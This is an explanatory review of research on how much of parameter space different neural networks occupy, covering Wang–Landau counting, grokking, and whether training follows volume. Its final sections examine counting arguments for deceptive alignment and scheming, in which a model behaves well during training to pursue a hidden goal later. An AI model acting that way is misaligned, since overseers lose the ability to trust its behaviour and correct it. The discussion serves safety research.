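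The same procedure works with two scores at once. In *Determining the density of states for classical statistical models*, Wang and Landau ran a walk over the energy of a system and a second quantity. For networks, the second quantity can be the test score. Suppose the test examples are (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1), and "yes" is again the correct answer for both. Two networks fit the training data. The one with weights (1, 1, 1) gets both test examples right, and the one with weights (1, 1, −1) gets both wrong. A network drawn at random from these two therefore has an average test accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing.

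### Why the walk reaches rare networks

A network with 100 binary weights has 2^100 ≈ 1.3 × 10^30 possible settings of those weights. If each of 100 training examples depends on a different weight, only one setting gets every example right. Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Density of states in neural networks* that visiting that many settings at one per nanosecond would take more than 10^13 years.

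If g is correct, the Wang–Landau walk needs only about 40,000 proposed flips on average to get from 50 right answers to all 100. At 90 right answers, nine out of ten proposed flips would make a correct weight wrong. An ordinary random walk accepts all of these harmful flips and soon drifts back towards 50. The Wang–Landau walk accepts only 12% of them, because there are about eight times as many networks with 89 right answers as with 90. It therefore moves down with probability 11% and up with probability 10%, which lets it wander across the whole range of scores.

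Learning g takes longer, but even a poor early estimate pushes the walk towards scores it has rarely visited. The walk begins around 50 right answers, where most networks are. While f is still e, once the walk has visited one score ten more times than a neighbouring score, it accepts a move back to the more visited score only about once in 22,000 attempts.

Wang and Landau checked their counts on a 32 by 32 grid of spins, whose exact counts are known. The average error in the logarithm of the count, g, was 0.035%. At the most common energies, where the counts are around 10^307, an average error puts the count off by a factor of about 1.3.

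### Ratios rather than volumes

The acceptance probabilities depend only on ratios between values of g, so the algorithm can find that one kind of network is a million times as common as another, but not how many there are of either. Absolute counts require more information. Wang and Landau used the fact that their spin grid has exactly two lowest-energy arrangements. Mele and colleagues made the walk cover every possible score, so that the counts had to add up to 2^N. In the three-weight network, the walk gives the ratios 1:2:1, and since the counts must total eight, they are 2, 4 and 2.

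The volume hypothesis concerns the share of networks that generalize well among those that fit the training data, so ratios are enough to assess it. Calculating the probability of drawing a network that fits the training data requires more than ratios, so these results can't be compared with figures such as the one for Pythia 31M.

Mele and colleagues counted networks by training error alone, so their results don't show how well the networks generalize. They found that the counts depend strongly on the data. When the task was to separate two distant clouds of points, most weight settings classified nearly all the points correctly or nearly all of them incorrectly. The two cases are equally common in their simplest networks, because flipping the sign of every weight reverses every answer. When they mislabeled some of the points, the most common score moved towards half right. So networks that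 fit well-structured data can be common even though networks that fit arbitrary labels are rare.

### Continuous weights in a bounded box

The range of continuous weights must be limited, because the volume would otherwise be infinite. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, confined every weight to the range from −2/√W to 2/√W, where W is the number of units per layer, because training works best with weights of roughly that size. The networks were tiny, with 116 to 258 parameters, and were trained on 40 points to distinguish two arms of a spiral.

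For each level of training loss, Zhang calculated the volume-weighted average test accuracy of all the networks in the box. This average, which physicists call the equilibrium value, was between 83% and 87%, while networks trained to the same loss with the Adam optimizer reached 71% to 78%. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 2,000 raised their accuracy by two to four points, but it was still nine to eleven points below the equilibrium value.

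Changing weights at random is too slow for larger networks. The later experiments use Wang–Landau molecular dynamics, which treats the weights as the coordinates of moving particles. A force pushes them towards scores with a lower running estimate of

S = log g.

The force on each weight depends on how the training loss and the test accuracy change with that weight. Software for training networks already computes the slope of the loss. Test accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful slope, so the researchers replace it with a smooth approximation. They also make the size of the updates proportional to 1/t at late times t, a schedule that Belardinelli and Pereyra proposed in *Fast algorithm to calculate density of states* to replace repeated square roots.

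Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, used this method on arithmetic, prediction from a table of real-world data, image recognition and language modelling. They kept the weights in the same kind of box that Zhang used. At low training loss, the typical network usually generalized at least as well as networks trained by gradient descent. They call this the high-entropy advantage because entropy here means the logarithm of volume.

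The 2026 journal version reports that the advantage is more pronounced in narrower networks and that, in one task, the advantage over Adam vanished at a width of 1,000 units. This was probably the largest network, which had 1,005,001 parameters, because a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units and one output has exactly that number. If so, the evidence for the advantage comes entirely from smaller networks. That is awkward for the volume hypothesis, which is supposed to explain why very large networks generalize.

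Typical networks can lose their advantage over trained ones without generalizing badly, because they could still be as accurate. Width also may not always be harmful. Zhang found that typical networks that fit the training data became less accurate as they got wider, but in the binary networks that Pakman and colleagues studied, they generally became slightly more accurate.

### Binary networks trained on up to 600 images

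Pakman and colleagues used the original random walk on image classifiers with binary weights. Their base network has one convolutional layer and two fully connected layers, with 75,958 weights. A deeper version has 76,282 weights and a wider one has 151,862. They trained each on 30, 300 or 600 images from ten classes, either handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST). A function drawn at random would fit even the 30 images only about once in 10^30 draws.

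To save time, they counted only networks with at most five training errors and a test accuracy within a ten-percentage-point range. They used preliminary runs to choose a range that included the most common accuracy. They divided the range into overlapping parts, ran a separate walk in each, and swapped networks between neighbouring walks. Each step flipped between three and nine weights. The longest run took 645 hours, or nearly four weeks, on a workstation with several graphics processors, and each of its walks made almost 970 million steps.

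Among networks with no training errors, the counts fall so quickly on both sides of the most common test accuracy that a network drawn at random would almost certainly score close to it. For the base network on digits, this accuracy was 28.5% with 30 training images, 66.6% with 300 and 75.0% with 600. SGD reached 55.9%, 78.3% and 81.7%, so its lead fell from 27.4 percentage points to 11.7 and then to 6.7.

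The table gives the lead over random fitting networks, in percentage points, both for SGD and for gradient descent on the full training set.

| Images and network | SGD: 30 | SGD: 300 | SGD: 600 | Full set: 30 | Full set: 300 | Full set: 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, base | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| Digits, deeper | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| Digits, wider | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
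| Clothing, base | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Clothing, deeper | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Clothing, wider | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

SGD's lead shrank in every case between 30 and 300 images, but between 300 and 600 it grew slightly in three of the six cases. These increases were about one point or less, and SGD's accuracy varied by several points between runs, so they may be noise. Some of the decreases may be noise too.

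SGD was also a rather weak baseline on the digits. With 600 images and the base network, full-batch gradient descent reached 88.5%, almost seven points more than SGD, and its lead over random networks was twice as large as SGD's. Both methods used BinaryConnect, which keeps a continuous copy of each weight for training but uses only its sign in the network. A better method for training binary networks might have a larger lead.

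Percentage points also make the trend look clearer than it is, because the difference between two accuracies shrinks as both approach 100%. With 30 digit images, random base networks made 1.7 times as many test errors as those trained by gradient descent on the full set, and with 600 they made 2.2 times as many. Between 30 and 600 images, this ratio rose for all three networks on digits and fell for all three on clothing. So random networks clearly improve with more data, but on digits they close in on the best trained networks only in percentage points.

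The walks may also have missed some of the fitting networks. Visiting all scores equally often doesn't guarantee reaching every group of networks with the same score. The walks could not pass through networks with more than five training errors, so they couldn't reach any group accessible only through such networks. Baldassi and colleagues found many such isolated solutions in shallow networks with discrete weights. In the binary image classifiers, the walks accepted about 40% of proposed changes, so the networks they visited had plenty of neighbours, but this isn't much evidence about groups they never visited.

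### Does the amount of data explain the disagreement?

Pakman and colleagues tried to reconcile two conflicting results. Peleg and Hein found that SGD beat guess-and-check, using at most 32 training images, whereas Yang and colleagues found that typical networks matched or beat trained ones, using far more data. Pakman and colleagues argue that both can be right. With few training examples, the networks that fit them vary widely in test accuracy, and gradient descent finds unusually good ones. A larger training set rules out more of the bad networks, so the typical network's accuracy approaches the trained one's. In their experiments, the test accuracies of networks that fit the training data clustered more tightly as the number of images rose.

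Dataset size can't be the only reason for the disagreement. Zhang's spiral experiment used only 40 training examples, close to the number in Peleg and Hein's experiments, yet typical networks beat trained ones by about ten points. However, the two tasks differ in many other ways.

Another likely reason is that the studies define a fitting network differently. Peleg and Hein, like Pakman and colleagues, accept every network that classifies the training examples correctly, however narrowly. Zhang's comparison and those of Yang and colleagues use networks with the same low training loss. When weights are confined to a box, a network can reach a low loss only if it classifies the examples confidently, so requiring a low loss excludes many fitting networks with boundaries close to the training points. Chiang and colleagues likewise found similar accuracy for random and trained networks only after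 matching their losses. Counting the same binary networks once by training error and once by loss would show how much this choice matters.

### More volume for networks that have grokked

Networks before and after grokking give a particularly clear comparison between memorizing and generalizing solutions. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, counted small transformers by training loss and test accuracy on three arithmetic tasks. In each task, the network had to calculate a result modulo 67 from two numbers, x and y. Half of the 4,489 possible pairs were used for training.

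For x + y and x² + y, training first reduced the loss and only later raised test accuracy. At the same low loss, networks that generalized occupied far more volume than networks that had only memorized. The gap between typical and trained networks was much larger than in the earlier work of Yang and colleagues.

A larger volume didn't make every task learnable. For x³ + xy² + y, AdamW failed to find a network that generalized, and the typical low-loss network didn't generalize either. Some networks reached about 20% test accuracy, compared with 1.5% for random guessing.

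Zhang and colleagues also tested an earlier theory that grokking resembles a first-order phase transition, such as freezing. If it did, networks with intermediate test accuracy should be rarer than both memorizing and generalizing ones, and this scarcity would form a barrier that training had to cross. They found no barrier. They instead compare grokking to the formation of glass, which happens when a liquid cools too fast for its molecules to settle into an orderly arrangement. The optimizer reduces the loss so quickly that the network gets stuck in a memorizing state, then drifts slowly towards the more common generalizing states.

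This is good evidence against a barrier visible in loss and test accuracy, but it can't rule out every barrier. Two networks with the same scores may lie far apart in parameter space, with no easy route between them. The sampling method's moves also depend on test accuracy, while an optimizer has only the training data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier theory concerned a different kind of network and different data.

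They tested the glass comparison by changing how the networks were trained. When they kept the norm of all the weights at 30, grokking largely disappeared and training stayed close to the equilibrium curve. They also built WanD, an optimizer that uses the Wang–Landau method with the training loss alone. On x + y it generalized after about 2,000 steps, roughly as fast as AdamW, with almost no delay between memorizing and generalizing. The norm of its weights grew to about 175, so small weights are not necessary for generalization. WanD is still unstable and sensitive to its settings, and they tested it only on arithmetic.

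### Larger in total but smaller locally

Fan and colleagues found that local volume fell as a network grokked. This finding and the result of Zhang and colleagues can both be right if generalizing regions are smaller but far more numerous. Local volume covers only one region, while the density of states covers all networks with the same training and test scores.

Zhang and colleagues suggest a different reason for the larger total. Other research found that grokked networks rely on a small part of their weights, so the rest can change freely. That should make each region larger rather than increase the number of regions, so it doesn't explain why Fan and colleagues measured a smaller region. Their method may have missed the extra volume, because the distance to the region's edge in a random direction stays short even if most weights are free.

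The two studies also used different networks, moduli and shares of training data. Measuring both quantities in the same network would show whether generalizing regions are smaller and more numerous, or whether the distances in random directions are misleading.

### Limits of binary weights and bounded boxes

Binary weights make the counting unambiguous because there are finitely many networks and it is impossible to double one layer's weights and halve the next layer's. But every weight has the same size, so training can't shrink unimportant weights or make the outputs more confident by scaling up a layer, both of which matter in ordinary networks. The results also don't show how volumes compare under a Gaussian initialization, where small weights are more common than large ones.

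The size of the box is a choice that can affect the result. With 1,005,001 parameters, almost all the networks in a box 10% wider lie outside the original box. The wider box may also change which networks count as having a low loss, because scaling up the weights can lower a network's loss without changing its answers. A larger box could therefore include networks that fit the training data less robustly, and the typical low-loss network might generalize worse.

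The grokking experiments used different weight limits for different layers, chosen to cover the values that weights usually reach in training. The advantage of typical networks over trained ones was large within those limits and small when the norm was fixed at 30. Fixing the norm changed both the training and the set of networks counted, so the comparison doesn't show how much the limits alone matter. Repeating the count with wider and narrower limits, and comparing each result with the same trained networks, would show this.

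Computing time limits such tests. Counting the transformers for x + y took 60 million updates and about 6,000 GPU hours, even though these transformers have only hundreds of thousands of parameters. The computation per update grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and larger networks may also need more updates.

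## Whether training favours large regions, and what follows for learned objectives

The amount of parameter space each kind of network occupies helps predict the result of training only if training tends to end in the larger regions. Scherlis and Belrose give an exact formula that separates the size of a region from the effect of training. On some simple image tasks, there is good evidence that size matters more than the effect of training. Arguments that training will produce a particular objective depend on size also mattering more for objectives, which is much harder to show.

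### Volume and concentration

Suppose two separate regions of parameter space, A and B, both have low training loss, but networks in A generalize well and networks in B generalize badly. The probability that the initial weights fall in A, written μ₀(A), is A's volume under the initialization distribution. Training multiplies the probability density at each weight setting θ by some factor f(θ). If training makes θ a thousand times as likely as it was at the start, f(θ) is 1,000.

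The probability that training ends in A is

P(A) = μ₀(A) · E_A[f],

where E_A[f] is the average of f over A, weighted by the initialization distribution. Dividing by the same expression for B and taking logarithms gives

log P(A)/P(B) = log μ₀(A)/μ₀(B) + log E_A[f]/E_B[f].

Scherlis and Belrose call the first term on the right the volume ratio and the second the density ratio. The volume hypothesis is that the density ratio is small compared with the volume ratio. The formula holds for every training method, so it isn't evidence for the hypothesis.

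That condition is hard to meet, because training has to raise the density enormously to reach either region. Suppose the initial probability of A is 1 in 10^1,000,000 and that of B is 1 in 10^1,010,000, so A is larger by 10,000 orders of magnitude. If training still ended in A half the time and in B half the time, it would have raised the average density by a factor of about 10^1,000,000 in A and 10^1,010,000 in B. These exponents differ by only 1%, but that difference cancels A's entire advantage in volume. Scherlis and Belrose note that f is 1 everywhere before training, so the density ratio should be small early on, but almost no networks have reached A or B by then.

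Repeated training runs also constrain the volume ratio and the density ratio. If 90 out of 100 runs end in A and 10 in B, the odds are 9 to 1, or just under one order of magnitude. Either the two volumes differ by about that much, or the density ratio nearly cancels the volume ratio. If A were larger by thousands of orders of magnitude and the density ratio didn't offset this, nobody would ever see a run end in B.

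In the strongest version of the volume hypothesis, training samples from the Bayesian posterior, whose density is proportional to ρ(θ)·exp(−L(θ)), where ρ is the initialization density and L the loss. All settings with the same loss would then have the same f, and the density ratio between regions of equal loss would be zero. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks. They endorse a weaker version, in which the volume ratio is still the larger term at the end of training for suitable choices of A and B. They don't say which choices are suitable, so a single counterexample would not refute it.

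### Why gradient descent is not a Bayesian sampler

Scherlis and Belrose use a quadratic loss to show how the strong version fails. Suppose a network has two weights, the loss has curvature 1 along the first and 10 along the second, and both weights start from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1. After time t, gradient descent with very small steps has multiplied each weight by e^(−ht), where h is the curvature along that weight. At t = 1 the standard deviations are 0.37 and 0.000045, so the distribution is about 8,100 times narrower in the steeper direction than in the flatter one.

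A Bayesian posterior with the same spread of 0.37 in the flat direction would have a spread of 0.12 in the steep one, which is only three times narrower. Two weight settings with the same loss can therefore have very different densities after gradient descent, depending on whether they are displaced in the flat direction or the steep one.

Adding random noise to each step would eventually correct this if the noise were equally strong in every direction, but the noise in SGD is stronger in steep directions. If its variance were exactly proportional to the curvature, the weights would in the long run spread equally far in both directions. Under a density proportional to exp(−L), they would spread only 1/√10 ≈ 0.32 times as far in the steep direction as in the other.

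This failure concerns the distribution of networks within one valley. Scherlis and Belrose therefore restrict the hypothesis to comparisons between valleys. Their restricted version says that the probability of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the initial probability of the neighborhood that contains it. Under this hypothesis, initialization determines the share of networks in each valley, and the optimizer only moves each network to the bottom of its valley.

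The strength of this claim depends on what "neighborhood" means. Without noise, each starting point leads to one end point, so the probability of ending in A is the initial probability of A's basin of attraction. If "neighborhood" means this basin, the claim is true by definition and has nothing to do with low-loss volume. If it means the low-loss region that their estimator measures, the claim requires every basin to be larger than its low-loss region by a similar factor. Small differences in relative width multiply across directions. Suppose A's basin is 100 times as wide as its low-loss region in each of a million directions, and B's is 101 times as wide. Under a uniform initialization distribution, the probability of ending in B per unit of low-loss volume is then 4,321 orders of magnitude higher than for A.

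Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring the set of starting points that lead to a given final behavior, perhaps using the training Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the final weights with respect to the initial ones. They expect the size of this set to match almost exactly the probability that training produces the behavior. Measuring it would allow a proper test of the hypothesis, which they leave to future work.

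### How often training and random sampling find the same function

The best-known evidence that training favours larger volumes compares functions instead of regions. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on 10,000 images to tell even digits from odd ones. They identified each network's function by the labels it gave to 100 test images. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible sets of labels.

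To find the probability that training produces each function, they trained a million networks from different initial weights. They stopped each one after the first pass through the data that left no training errors, and counted how often the networks produced each set of test labels.

They could not estimate the corresponding probability for random sampling by drawing networks and checking each one, because no random network would ever fit 10,000 images, so they used a Gaussian process instead. In a very wide network with random weights, each output is the sum of so many small contributions that the outputs for any set of images follow a joint Gaussian distribution. Its covariances can be calculated from the network's design. Conditioning this distribution on the training labels gives a distribution over the test labels, and they drew another million samples from it.

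SGD and random sampling agreed closely. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under each method. Their probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten, whereas the average function that fits the training data has a probability of about 10^−30. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for convolutional networks on photographs of clothing, for a recurrent network on film reviews, and for several optimizers other than SGD.

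The probability of a function here includes all the weight settings that produce it, wherever they lie, so this tests total volume. It indicates that the density ratio was small for the most common functions, but it can't show whether the same is true of rare ones, because a function with a probability far below one in a million would not appear in either sample.

Mingard and colleagues explain the agreement by the enormous range of the volumes. If the volumes of different functions vary over hundreds of orders of magnitude, an optimizer that distorts the odds by a few orders of magnitude will still mostly find the functions with the largest volumes. They compare this to evolution, where a search can reach common structures first because there are more ways to arrive at them. This explanation doesn't require training to reach equilibrium, which matters because they stopped training as soon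 as the networks fitted the data.

If the explanation is right, the agreement should also get worse when the volumes are closer together. To test this, they assigned random labels to 20% of the training images, which weakens the bias towards simple functions. With these labels, the average error was 5.8% for random sampling and 13.4% for the trained networks. The functions that both methods found accounted for 99.3% of the probability under random sampling but only 24.3% under training. So the optimizer still found nearly all the high-volume functions, but about three quarters of its runs ended in functions that never appeared in the random sample.

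Even with correct labels, training had some effect of its own. With the Adam optimizer and the standard classification loss, average test error rose from 1.13% to 2.67% when the batch size went from 32 to 512. Random sampling has no batch size, so this difference must come from the density ratio.

A common objection is that the Gaussian process describes infinitely wide networks. Mingard and colleagues chose wide layers to stay close to that limit. They cite Wenzel and colleagues, who sampled finite-width networks and found larger differences between Bayesian and trained networks. In direct comparisons on small finite networks, gradient descent has often generalized better than random sampling, although this advantage mostly shrinks as the training set grows. Mingard and colleagues likewise found a much tighter correlation with 20,000 training images than with 1,000.

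For their main comparison, Mingard and colleagues also used squared error with targets of 1 and −1, so the Gaussian process favors networks whose outputs are close to those values. Guess-and-check does not favor such networks, which may be one reason random sampling did worse there.

Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the density ratio differs between optimizers. Adaptive methods such as Adam resemble natural gradient descent, which measures each step by how much it changes the network's outputs. This partly removes the advantage of functions that many weight settings produce, and could explain why adaptive methods often generalize worse than SGD. There is little evidence for this. Mingard and colleagues found only slight differences between optimizers, and Fan and colleagues found that networks trained with AdamW generally had larger local volumes than those trained with SGD, the opposite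 of what the suggestion implies.

### Does long training make SGD Bayesian?

Theorists have also asked whether SGD would approach the Bayesian posterior if it ran for long enough. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) sets out the usual conditions: small steps, batches much smaller than the training set, and gradient noise whose covariance changes slowly across parameter space. SGD then behaves like a sampler whose temperature rises with the learning rate and falls with the batch size. At a higher temperature, the sampler favours low loss less strongly. But the quadratic example shows that slowly changing noise isn't enough. The noise there is the same everywhere, and SGD still doesn't approach the posterior unless the noise is also equally strong in every direction.

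*Almost Bayesian* uses a different model, in which the weights diffuse as if through a porous material. This accounts for the observation that weights late in training drift more slowly than ordinary random motion would carry them. When SGD settles down locally, its density is proportional to

exp(−L(θ)/D),

where L is the average loss per example and D measures how freely the weights can move on a chosen length scale. A Bayesian posterior for m training examples contains exp(−m·L(θ)) instead, so SGD samples from the posterior at a different temperature. The paper reports experiments that support this correspondence.

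The result applies to an area in which D is roughly constant, so it describes the density within one area, where Scherlis and Belrose think the Bayesian picture fails, and doesn't give the odds between two areas with different values of D. It also assumes large batches and a diffusion rate that is effectively the same in all directions. On the odds between areas, the paper says that SGD favours some more than the posterior does because it cannot reach others in a reasonable time. These differences are part of the density ratio, and measuring volumes would not reveal them.

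How long training must run before it samples from the posterior depends on the noise. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that the order of limits can matter. If the noise goes to zero before training time goes to infinity, the network can stay wherever its starting point led it, whereas in the opposite order it samples from the posterior. To move between two valleys, the network needs noise to carry it over the ridge that separates them, and the waiting time grows exponentially with the height of the ridge relative to the temperature. A ratio of 50 multiplies the wait by about e^50, or 5 × 10^21. Real training runs are finite and may be closer to the case where the noise goes to zero first.

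Even a sampler that ran forever would not favour regions according to their volume under the initialization distribution, because the effect of its starting point would eventually disappear. In the equation that *Phase Transitions in Attention* uses, the Gaussian factor in the final distribution comes from weight decay, and its variance is the temperature divided by the strength of the decay. This Gaussian can be much wider or narrower than the one used to draw the initial weights. Since the width of the Gaussian can change which of two regions is more probable, a theorem about long training doesn't justify using volumes measured under the initialization distribution.

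### Counting arguments about objectives

Some people have used the number of possible solutions to predict which objective an AI will learn. Evan Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, considers a model that behaves well in training only because it wants to survive training and pursue some other goal later. Such a model would get the same training score as an honest one, so which of them training produces depends on what the process favours besides a high score.

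Hubinger considers two possibilities. Training may be highly path-dependent, so that small early differences lead to very different models. He cites language models that generalized quite differently after fine-tuning on identical data. In the path-dependent case, he argues from the steps that training would take and does not use volume. Alternatively, nearly all runs may arrive at the same kind of simple solution. He leans slightly towards this view, partly because of the results of Mingard and colleagues.

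Under the second view, he divides a model into a world model, a planning procedure and an objective. He assumes that honest and deceptive models need the same world model and planning procedure, so he compares only their objectives. An honest model has to store the objective its developers intend, or a reliable way to find it out. A deceptive model can store any long-term goal, such as making paperclips, and work out while running that it should behave well for now. There are far more goals of this kind, and the simplest takes fewer bits to specify than a complicated intended objective.

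Deceptive models have to reason for longer, so a preference for fast computation would make them less likely. Hubinger doubts that this preference is strong, because networks barely large enough to fit their training data tend to generalize worst. He concludes that training would probably produce deceptive models by default. When asked, he put the chance at about 70% for language models scaled up indefinitely and 90% for reinforcement learning in complex environments, but asked readers not to take the numbers too seriously.

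Robert Kirk raised a good objection in the comments. A deceptive model also needs information about what training rewards, since it has to act accordingly. If its world model already contains this information, an honest model can use the same information as its goal, and its objective need not have a longer description. Hubinger partly anticipates this. He thinks that pointing reliably at the right part of the world model itself takes extra weights, which a deceptive model avoids by computing what to do each time. They disagree about how many weights each arrangement would take, and nobody can yet determine this by inspecting a network.

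Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* gives two versions of the counting argument. In the strict version, models that scheme can have many different goals and still get high reward, while other models need fairly specific goals. More of the high-reward models are therefore schemers, so other things equal we should expect training to select one. Carlsmith gives more weight to a version he calls hazy. It assigns scheming substantial probability because there seem to be many ways for it to arise and no clear reason why training would avoid them all. He admits that this argument is not especially principled.

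### The reply from overfitting

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) respond that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalize. They consider a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit all 992 examples. Almost all of these functions get nearly every other problem wrong. If training picked one at random, it would essentially never find a network that can add, yet trained networks do generalize.

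They conclude that we can't assign equal probability to every possibility just because we don't know which is more likely, since the resulting probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities. A die lands on each face equally often, but its possible orientations aren't equally likely, because it almost never comes to rest on a corner. They think this objection also applies to the hazy version, and put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1%.

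The addition example refutes the argument that counts functions, but not the one that counts weight settings, because a simple function has vastly more weight settings than a complicated one. Hubinger replied that his argument had always been about weight settings, but added that nobody understands parameter space well enough to count them properly. Some later comments on the essay treat counting and simplicity as the same argument, since a shorter description leaves more bits free to take any value. The bound of Buzaglo and colleagues works in a similar way. If one objective leaves 100 more weights free than another, and each weight can take 16 values, it has about 10^120 times as many settings, all else being equal.

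Counting weight settings also resolves much of the complaint about equal probabilities. Developers choose the initialization distribution, so the volume ratio has a definite value and no one has to assume that all possibilities are equally likely. For the density ratio, the argument still depends on a similar assumption, that training doesn't favour some low-loss settings much more than others. Belrose and Pope's objection therefore still applies to the density ratio, which volume measurements can't settle.

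They also reject the idea that a network has a separate objective that could be replaced without changing anything else. A network that kept its objective separate would need extra capacity to store information useful for goals it doesn't have. They expect networks to learn many habits for particular situations, which people may then describe as goals. If so, Hubinger's comparison of objectives of different lengths doesn't describe real networks. But networks that behave identically in training could still behave differently in new situations, and one could compare the volumes of the regions that produce each behavior.

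A May 2026 forum post, *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, takes a position between the two sides. It uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. The paradox asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer is 1/3 if we choose the chord's endpoints at random on the circle, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random within the circle. Sorting future AI systems by their goals is also just one of many ways to describe them, and another description might give very different proportions.

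In the comments on the post, a critic argued that friendly goals would be a tiny share of possible goals under almost any description not deliberately chosen to favor them. The author replied that very few of the possible DNA sequences for an animal as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The author still accepts that counts are some evidence, but thinks they are weaker evidence the further they are from the actual training process. By that standard, a count of weight settings under the real initialization distribution is better evidence than a count of goals.

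### What an argument from volume would require

A region defined by training loss or KL divergence can contain networks with different objectives, so its volume doesn't show how much space networks with a particular objective take up. The measurement therefore can't by itself support a claim that training will produce a certain objective because networks with that objective take up more volume. If a deceptive network gives the same answers as an honest one on every input in the measurement, the KL divergence between them is zero, and the volume measured around the honest network can include the deceptive one. Adding inputs on which the two differ would separate them, but Hubinger warns that a deceptive model may misbehave only in situations that its developers can't generate.

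The results of Mingard and colleagues have the same limitation. They compare labels on at most 100 test inputs, although Hubinger describes them as comparing the probabilities of final sets of weights. Two networks with different objectives could agree on all of those labels.

The volumes also have to be precise enough to compare. Hubinger asks how many bits of extra pressure developers would need to make honest models the more likely result, and suggests that 10 bits might be easy to supply and 10,000 very hard. As volume ratios, these are factors of about 1,000 and 10^3,010. For Pythia 31M, changing only the tolerance in the search for the region's edge changes the estimate by far more than either factor. The random-direction method therefore can't distinguish a 10-bit difference from a 10,000-bit one, and it measures only one region, while the argument requires the total volume. The Wang–Landau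 method compares total volumes, but researchers have used it only on networks with up to about a million weights.

Any ranking would also have to hold when the scale of the weights or the width of the initialization distribution changes. When training happens in stages, the formula of Scherlis and Belrose applies to each stage separately, but for a later stage μ₀ must be the distribution of weights when that stage begins. If a model acquires its objective during reinforcement learning, the relevant quantity is therefore how common each objective is near the pretrained weights, which could be very different from how common it is among random networks.

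Finally, the density ratio has to be small. The best evidence for this comes from classification tasks in which a few functions have far more volume than all the others. When Mingard and colleagues used random labels to weaken that dominance, training no longer followed volume closely. The fine-tuning results that Hubinger cites are also awkward for the argument. If runs on identical data regularly generalize in different ways, the odds between those outcomes are moderate, so either their volumes are nearly equal or the density ratio cancels most of the difference in volume.

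### Equal training scores, different objectives

Huang, Fan, Pakman, Zhang and their colleagues compare networks by test accuracy, poisoning or training data. None measures the volumes of networks that behave alike in training but pursue different objectives. Scherlis and Belrose compare only poisoned and ordinary networks. EleutherAI's benchmark test of misaligned models came closer, but measured their sensitivity to weight changes rather than their volume.

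A comment on Belrose and Pope's essay describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The agent learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in about 2% of the training episodes, the agent learned to collect it. The volume hypothesis would explain the first result if networks that go right occupy more of the low-loss region than networks that seek the coin. Moving the coin raises the loss of networks that only go right, which explains the second result without the volume hypothesis.

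Guess-and-check could test the idea on a smaller problem. Hubinger describes networks that learn to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another, and that go by color when the colors are later swapped. Researchers could draw random networks until 100 of them fit 16 such images, which would take about 65,000 draws per fitting network if random networks did no better than random functions. Dividing the number that go by color on the swapped images by the number that go by shape would give the volume ratio. The same calculation for 100 networks trained on the 16 images would give the final odds, and dividing those odds by the volume ratio would give the density ratio.
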